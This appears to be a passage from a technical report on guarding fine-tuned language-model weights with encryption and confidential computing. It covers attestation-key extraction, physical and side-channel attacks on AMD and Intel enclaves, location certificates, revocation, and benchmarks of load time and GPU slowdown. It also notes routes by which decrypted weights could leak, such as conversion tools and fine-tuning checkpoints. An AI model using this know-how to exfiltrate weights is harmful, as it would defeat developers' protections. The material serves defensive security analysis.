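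*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a newer attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without an interposer. It combines a flaw that lets the attacker run code on the chip's security processor with weak access controls on the component that stores the seed. AMD derives each attestation key from the seed and the chip's firmware version, so an attacker with the seed can claim that the machine has an update it lacks. Requiring the latest firmware is therefore not enough to exclude a compromised Milan chip. The attack applies to one older processor generation, but an administrator with no physical access to the server might be able to use it.

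### Why there is no quick fix

Changing the memory encryption requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update (a change to a processor's built-in instructions) cannot fix current processors. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with up to 1 TB on server processors. Returning to that design would not help here, because even a small language model would not fit.

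Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional integrity mode, which stores a 28-bit check value with each 64-byte line of memory. Intel (2025) says that this mode gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but still provides only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against replay. The check values also take up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, which makes the server less reliable.

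Programmers can also make sensitive values look different each time the program writes them to memory. Intel notes that adding randomness only once enlarges the attacker's dictionary, while changing it with every write needs extra storage. Changing it every time may be practical for a few keys, but the programmer has to find every place where the software handles them.

### When the customer owns the building

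The chip makers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. Intel does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the DDR5 attack.

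In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier accepts that the attacks need physical access but objects that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Chuang and colleagues argue more specifically that the manufacturers designed these processors for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

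The hardware's location therefore matters, and ordinary attestation does not reveal it. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers: "We don't know where the hardware is". The article says that physical security at large cloud providers makes an attack much harder, though it is unclear whether a government could compel a provider to attack its own machines.

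The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is workable for a model on a rented cloud server, because the customer can't enter the data centre and the cloud company has a reputation to protect. It is much harder to accept for a model in a customer's own data centre. The customer may be the person the developer suspects of wanting a copy, and can open the server without anyone outside the building noticing. NVIDIA's designs for customers' premises are meant to keep the weights from the platform operator, but they don't cover physical attacks, which that operator is best placed to carry out.

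The hardware still makes the weights harder to steal. A hospital employee can no longer copy them with an ordinary debugging tool, and a remote intruder can't install an interposer. A real hospital also has little reason to risk a lawsuit by attacking its own server. A rival that buys a licence under another company's name has more to gain. Spending $1,000 on equipment would not deter it, although it would also need skilled people.

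### Side channels

A side channel lets an attacker learn information from a computer's behaviour without having the key. For language models, the evidence so far suggests that side channels endanger the customer's prompts more than the developer's weights. On Intel TDX, researchers have recovered users' prompts by watching which parts of memory a program accesses as it splits text into tokens, because different words cause different accesses.

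The weights are less exposed to this method. In a model such as Qwen3-8B, every token passes through the same matrices in the same order, whatever numbers they contain. The access pattern can therefore reveal the architecture but not the changes made by fine-tuning. For a fine-tune of an open model, the architecture is already public. In models that send different tokens through different groups of weights, the pattern may reveal more about the prompt.

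The weights may still leak after the key is released. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, reports that nobody has systematically studied side channels specific to transformers (the architecture of most language models) in trusted hardware. The unexamined features include attention patterns and the cache that a model uses to avoid repeating work on earlier tokens.

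Memory encryption does not prevent leakage through electromagnetic emissions, because the processor has to compute on decrypted numbers and its electrical activity can depend on their values. *Kraken* (2026) presents a proof of concept in which researchers detected leakage from a language model on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, in the far field (beyond the chip's immediate surroundings). The result is more a warning than a practical theft, because detecting leakage is much easier than recovering billions of weights.

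*Kraken* points out that an attacker who knows the public base model has to extract only the weights changed by a LoRA fine-tune. An adapter's small size makes it quick to encrypt, but it also leaves a side-channel attacker with less to extract.

### Proving where a machine is

Until the hardware improves, a broker can ask for evidence of who controls a machine as well as what it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each processor it owns, recording the processor's unique identifier. After the usual attestation, the broker compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

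An attacker who steals an attestation key from their own server can't use it to impersonate a server in a guarded data centre. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the attacker's processor, whose identifier doesn't match the guarded server's. This prevents the forgery described above, provided the attacker can't physically reach a certified machine.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar system that Intel is developing for its own processors. AMD lets registered cloud providers use an attestation key that identifies them. As Sakurai notes, AMD's system does not appear to be open to other organisations, while TEE Anchor works across manufacturers.

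None of these certificates solves the problem of an untrusted hospital. If the hospital signs the certificate, the developer learns only that the server belongs to the hospital. A certificate would be more useful if it came from an independent data centre that houses the server and keeps the hospital's staff away from it, but many hospitals want the model on their own premises. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that registers the locations of processors, uses measures such as in-person witnesses and tamper-evident radio tags. Similar measures could make an on-site attack easier to detect, but they would add considerable expense.

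Site controls such as guards also do little against software-only attacks, because an administrator could exploit a flaw like the one in Milan without physical access to the server.

### Revocation and short authorisation periods

When someone discovers that an attestation key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. Sakurai warns that this may take time, because someone must first report the leak. An organisation that issues its own certificates can revoke one sooner. The developer can act faster still by having the broker block the processor's identifier, so its next request fails.

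Someone has to notice that a key was stolen before anyone can respond, but evidence forged with a stolen key looks the same as real evidence. The machine in the TEE.fail experiment had a clean record. A broker might become suspicious if one processor appeared to be running in two places at once, but a careful attacker could switch off the real server before using its key.

Short authorisation periods that must be renewed, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, limit how long a genuine machine keeps running after the developer withdraws approval. They also let the broker require a security update at each renewal. But a forged machine can renew with its stolen key until someone blocks it, and it can ignore any instruction to erase the weights.

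Copying the weights also takes much less time than any practical renewal interval. At one gigabit per second, a 16 GB model transfers in just over two minutes. With hourly renewals, a thief who started as soon as the model loaded would finish almost an hour before the next check.

If only the master key has leaked, the developer can still remove the encrypted file from a public hub, which helps if the thief has not downloaded it yet. This is more likely to work if the file has been in a private repository from the start. Once someone has copied the decrypted weights, they no longer need the encrypted file, the key or the broker. The copy will keep working on any suitable computer, and any patient records the model memorised will remain in every copy.

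## Costs in load time, memory and speed, and compatibility with serving frameworks

Encrypting the weights adds a delay only when a server loads the model, whereas protecting the GPU slows communication between the CPU and the GPU for as long as the server runs. A hospital that restarts its server once a week will hardly notice a load that takes two minutes longer, but with a 5% loss of speed it would lose the equivalent of more than eight hours of computing a week.

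### Load times for encrypted files

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on a server with 512 GB of main memory. They averaged each benchmark over 20 runs. For the tests with real serving software, they used vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose library for running and training models. The table gives load times in seconds.

| Model | Transformers, ordinary file | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, ordinary file | vLLM, encrypted |
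|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.6 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.6 | 50.2 | 3.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

Encrypted models took 2 to 6 times as long to load in Transformers and 6 to 20 times as long in vLLM. According to the paper's text, loading in vLLM took about 8 times as long on average, but the figures in its table average about 13. The load times in the text, 3.5 seconds for the smallest encrypted model and nearly 100 for the largest, don't match the table either, so the text may describe an earlier run.

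Once the weights are on the accelerator, they are the same numbers as in an ordinary file, and the model runs at the same speed. Qwen3-32B generated 42.9 tokens per second in vLLM from the encrypted file and 43.1 from the ordinary one. In Transformers, the speeds were 10.4 and 10.3.

Customers notice the longer load less when the software does other slow work at start-up. After loading Qwen3-32B, vLLM took another 218 seconds to produce its first token, with or without encryption, probably because it compiles and tests the model first. Encryption therefore lengthened the whole start-up by 46%, from 226 to 330 seconds. Transformers produced its first token within a seventh of a second of loading, so encryption made its whole start-up take five times as long.

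### Copying takes longer than decrypting

Zhu and colleagues also timed the loading of a single tensor of about 300 MiB, using PyTorch. It took 0.41 seconds, in three main steps:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Copy the ciphertext into a new buffer | 0.185 |
| Decrypt it | 0.055 |
| Convert the result into a Python object | 0.168 |

At 0.055 seconds per tensor of this size, AES processes a little over 5 GiB per second, so decrypting the 61.6 GiB of Qwen3-32B should take about 12 seconds. Scaling all three steps to the full model gives 87 seconds, most of the 104 seconds that encryption added in vLLM. Each of the two copying steps moved less than 2 GiB per second, which is slow for main memory. The operating system probably spent much of the copying time finding and clearing new memory for the copies.

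The delay therefore comes mainly from the library, not the cryptography. Zhu and colleagues made few changes to the Safetensors code so that people could adopt the library quickly, and they plan to remove redundant buffers. A version that only had to decrypt could load Qwen3-32B in vLLM in about 20 seconds. Version 0.2.3 decrypts a tensor's chunks in parallel, but even instant decryption would have saved only 14% of the time in this test.

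Copying also accounts for most of the added time when the developer saves a model. Saving the same tensor took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption; copying added 0.17 seconds and encryption itself added 0.05. Saving whole models took about 62% longer on average.

A program has to wait for a tensor to be converted to Python even when the library already holds a decrypted copy. A second request for the same tensor took 0.19 seconds in PyTorch, compared with 0.04 seconds for an ordinary file.

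### Cached files and cold disks

The ordinary vLLM load read 61.6 GiB in 7.6 seconds, or about 8 GiB per second, which is unrealistically fast for the 7,200 rpm hard disk that held the files. Such disks typically read no more than about 0.25 GB per second, and even the encrypted load was faster than that. The server had 512 GB of memory and ran each test 20 times, so the operating system had probably kept the files in memory after an earlier run.

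A server that has just started has to read the file from its disk first. If R is the number of seconds this takes, and the loader finishes reading before it does anything else, encryption lengthens the vLLM load by a factor of

(R + 111.9) / (R + 7.6).

The 61.6 GiB equal 66.1 GB, so a hard disk that reads 0.25 GB per second takes R = 264 seconds to read them. The table compares this hard disk with other typical disks.

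| Where the file is | Ordinary load | Encrypted load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in main memory | 8 s | 112 s | 14.6 |
| Fast solid-state disk, 7 GB/s | 17 s | 121 s | 7.1 |
| Older solid-state disk, 0.5 GB/s | 140 s | 244 s | 1.7 |
| Hard disk, 0.25 GB/s | 272 s | 376 s | 1.4 |

Encryption adds the same 104 seconds in every row. With a slow disk, a loader could save some of that time by decrypting one tensor while reading the next. But companies that need to start servers quickly buy fast disks, and they would notice the delay most.

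### Memory

In a test that read every tensor of Qwen3-32B with PyTorch, encryption raised peak main memory from 60 to 181 GiB. The library can hold three copies of a tensor at once: the ciphertext, the decrypted weights and the Python object. With NumPy, which makes an extra copy even of unencrypted files, the peak rose by about half, to a similar level.

Serving frameworks need much less main memory because they move the weights to the accelerator while loading them. Peak main memory for Qwen3-32B rose from 6.0 to 9.5 GiB in Transformers and stayed at about 12.5 GiB in vLLM. In Transformers, the increase was close to 3.5 GiB for each of the three largest models. This is about the size of one of Qwen's published files for these models, so Transformers probably frees the decrypted copies after loading each file. Accelerator memory did not change.

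Saving an encrypted model takes more memory on the developer's machine than saving an ordinary one. For Qwen3-32B, memory use peaked at 184 GiB with encryption and 122 GiB without.

### How much a protected GPU slows the model

A developer who releases the key only to trusted hardware also accepts the slowdown that hardware causes. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reported that a protected system ran at up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected one. The test used B300 GPUs in a virtual machine with Intel TDX, a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, and SGLang, a serving framework similar to vLLM, patched for confidential mode.

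The 98% figure is close to the best case. NVIDIA tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging just under 4%. It fell by 2% or less in only two combinations. The unprotected system also ran without an SGLang option meant to speed up communication between GPUs, and enabling it might have widened the gap.

Other groups have measured performance losses ranging from almost none to nearly half. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found their smallest and largest losses on the same server, depending on the software. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, both tested unmodified vLLM on the B300. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil,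 sells access to models running in trusted hardware. The figures for the older H100 come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

| Source | GPU | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
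| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Four models, standard vLLM | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | 30–48% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report their two speed losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the protected speed. The table divides it by the unprotected speed, as the other groups do.

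### Why the measurements differ

All the groups that tested the newer Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode agree that the GPU itself calculates at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from messages between the CPU and the GPU, which confidential mode encrypts.

To produce the next token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs. On the B200, sending one job took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM sends about 185 jobs per step when it runs Qwen3.5-9B. The extra time per step is therefore

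185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.3 ms.

Protection raised the time per step from 4.5 ms to 6.8 ms and cut throughput by a third. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the GPU jobs as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that the CPU can start with a single message. vLLM already uses such graphs but splits them at every layer, so 185 messages remain.

A second delay follows each step, when the token the GPU produced is copied to the CPU. Normally this copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the CPU waits for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The patched version of SGLang moves the wait to a separate thread so that the main program can continue. This patch accounts for most of the difference between the two SGLang rows in the table.

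vLLM users can recover part of the loss without a patch. By default, vLLM overlaps the end of one step with the start of the next, which does not work well when the copies have to queue. Yin and Wang switched this off with the option `--no-async-scheduling`, and throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on the unprotected system. Without protection, the same option made vLLM slower, so an administrator should use it only in confidential mode.

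The fixed delay from each message matters less when the GPU has more work to do. The delay between tokens in Kimi K2.6 more than doubled with a single user sending short prompts, but rose by 49% with 32 users and long prompts. A hospital where a few doctors use the model at a time should therefore expect a larger slowdown than a busy public service. Speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, adds more messages. In Verma and Drean's tests, it roughly tripled the slowdown on one GPU.

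*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that the overhead shrank as models grew and was close to zero for a model with 70 billion weights. Wang and colleagues instead saw a greater loss in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in the smaller Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B uses, so the GPU has less work between messages. Yin and Wang also measured larger losses in models of this kind.

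Splitting a model across several Blackwell GPUs slows it further because the links between them are encrypted too. With patched software on eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% for answers of 256. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput.

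The protection takes up very little GPU memory, a fixed 700 MB out of about 183 GB on a B200.

### Loading weights into a protected GPU

Confidential mode also slows the transfer of the weights. On the B300, the usual rate from main memory to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second. At these rates, transferring the 66.1 GB of Qwen3-32B would take 5.9 seconds instead of 1.2. For the B200, Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another. Even at the lower rate, the transfer would take 19 seconds, much less than the delay CryptoTensors adds.

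A standard loader is much slower than these rates. vLLM's default Safetensors loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, onto a protected B300, while fastsafetensors took 36 seconds. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by adapting fastsafetensors to open eight separate encrypted channels to the GPU and prepare them in advance. Protection was on in all three tests, so they don't show how much of the 287 seconds was due to protection.

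Pinned memory can slow transfers to the GPU in confidential mode, although programmers often use it to speed them up. The operating system locks this memory in place so that the GPU can read it directly. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second from pinned memory in confidential mode, and 15 from ordinary memory.

Slow loading matters most to a company that switches between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra et al., 2025) found that swapping models took longer with protection on, according to Wang and colleagues.

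Zhu and colleagues did not test CryptoTensors in a confidential virtual machine, so the load time with both together is unknown. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time to start the virtual machine and complete attestation.

### What "no code changes" covers

Zhu and colleagues replaced the Safetensors library in Transformers and vLLM with their own without changing either framework. Their library keeps the names and arguments of the functions for opening a file and reading a tensor, and it opens ordinary files at nearly the same speed as the original.

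The developer does have to change the code that saves a model, by adding one argument with the encryption settings:

```
save_file(model, model_out, config=config, metadata=metadata)
```

On the customer's side, the replacement works only when the framework reads weights through the Safetensors library, which several faster ways of loading a model do not use.

### Memory shared between processes

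When two programs on one server map the same Safetensors file, the operating system keeps one copy in main memory for both. *DeepServe* (2025), a system for running language models at scale, uses this by loading Safetensors files into the operating system's cache before it needs them. Each process then reads its part from there.

Programs that load the same encrypted file share only the ciphertext, and each has to decrypt its own copy. Four processes running Qwen3-8B on CPUs can share one 16 GB set of ordinary weights. With CryptoTensors, they would need four decrypted sets, or 64 GB, plus up to 16 GB for the cached ciphertext. The operating system can discard cached file pages when memory runs short and read them again later, but it can't do this with decrypted weights. On a GPU server, the problem mostly disappears after start-up because each process frees its copies in main memory once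 the weights are on the GPU.

### Fast loaders and direct disk access

Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025) found in *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* that the ordinary Safetensors library, which handles tensors one at a time, used at most 5 of the 28 GB per second that their four solid-state disks could deliver. Their library, fastsafetensors, copies large blocks of the file to the GPU and then divides them into tensors. It loaded models 4.8 to 7.5 times as fast and cut the start-up time of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights in vLLM from 16.0 to 6.9 seconds.

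Customers can turn on fastsafetensors in vLLM with `--load-format fastsafetensors`, as vLLM's *Loading model weights with fastsafetensors* describes. But fastsafetensors reads files with its own code, which does not decrypt them, so it would copy the ciphertext in a CryptoTensors file to the GPU and treat it as weights. The Run:ai Model Streamer, another vLLM option, probably has the same problem. It sends many tensors to the GPU at once and gave moderate gains in *Breaking the Ice*.

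Bulk loading could work with encryption because each encrypted tensor has the same length and position as the original. A loader could copy the ciphertext in bulk and decrypt it in place on the GPU, but someone would have to write the decryption step, and the data keys would have to reach the GPU. Tensorizer already combines fast loading with encryption, but in its own file format.

fastsafetensors can also use GPUDirect Storage, which moves data from the disk to the GPU without passing through the CPU or main memory. CryptoTensors decrypts on the CPU, so it cannot use this shortcut. Confidential mode probably rules it out as well. Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the equivalent for network cards, because the GPU may not exchange data directly with devices outside the protected area. A newer standard called TDISP would bring such devices inside that area, but their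 system did not yet support it.

Loading is only slightly slower without direct disk access. Yoshimura and colleagues loaded a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 26.4 GB per second with direct disk access and 25.8 GB per second without it. Most of their speed gain came from copying in large blocks.

### Models split across GPUs

A framework that splits a model across eight GPUs usually runs one process per GPU. Yoshimura and colleagues describe how each process uses the Safetensors library to load only its slice of a matrix. For Qwen3-32B, each process loads roughly 7.7 GiB in total.

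CryptoTensors decrypts a whole tensor even when a process needs only a slice, so each of the eight processes would decrypt nearly all 61.6 GiB, or almost 500 GiB in total. At the speed measured for a single tensor, each process would take about 87 seconds, and longer if the processes competed for memory. Adding GPUs would not reduce this time. Zhu and colleagues do not report a test with a split model.

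fastsafetensors handles split models in a way that would suit encryption better. Each process reads different files, and the GPUs then exchange the slices over the fast links between them. If a decrypting loader did the same, each tensor would need decrypting only once, and eight processes could share the 87 seconds of work and finish in about 11. Encrypted links would not slow the exchange much, since Verma and Drean found that large transfers between protected B300s kept 89% of their normal speed.

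### Quantization and further fine-tuning

Software has to read the weights before it can quantize them. A developer can quantize the model before encrypting it so that customers don't have to. This also shortens loading, because load time depends mainly on the number of bytes. At four bits per weight, Qwen3-32B has about a quarter as much data as at 16 bits, so encryption should add roughly 26 seconds instead of 104.

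A framework that quantizes weights while loading them should also work, since the library has already decrypted them. A tool that converts models to another format is riskier for the developer because, with the modified library installed, it would read the decrypted weights and write them to an unencrypted GGUF file.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Training programs save their progress regularly, and existing programs don't pass the extra encryption argument, so they would write the complete model to disk unencrypted even if the customer didn't intend to copy it. LoRA reduces the risk because the program normally saves only the new adapter, but merging the adapter into the model and saving the result would expose the whole model.

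An approved virtual machine could encrypt everything it saves, but training there would be slower. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took about 10 to 13% longer with protection on. In Verma and Drean's tests, full fine-tuning lost 18 to 21% of its speed and LoRA lost 30 to 32%. LoRA slowed more because the GPU has less to calculate in each step, while the CPU still sends many of the same messages.
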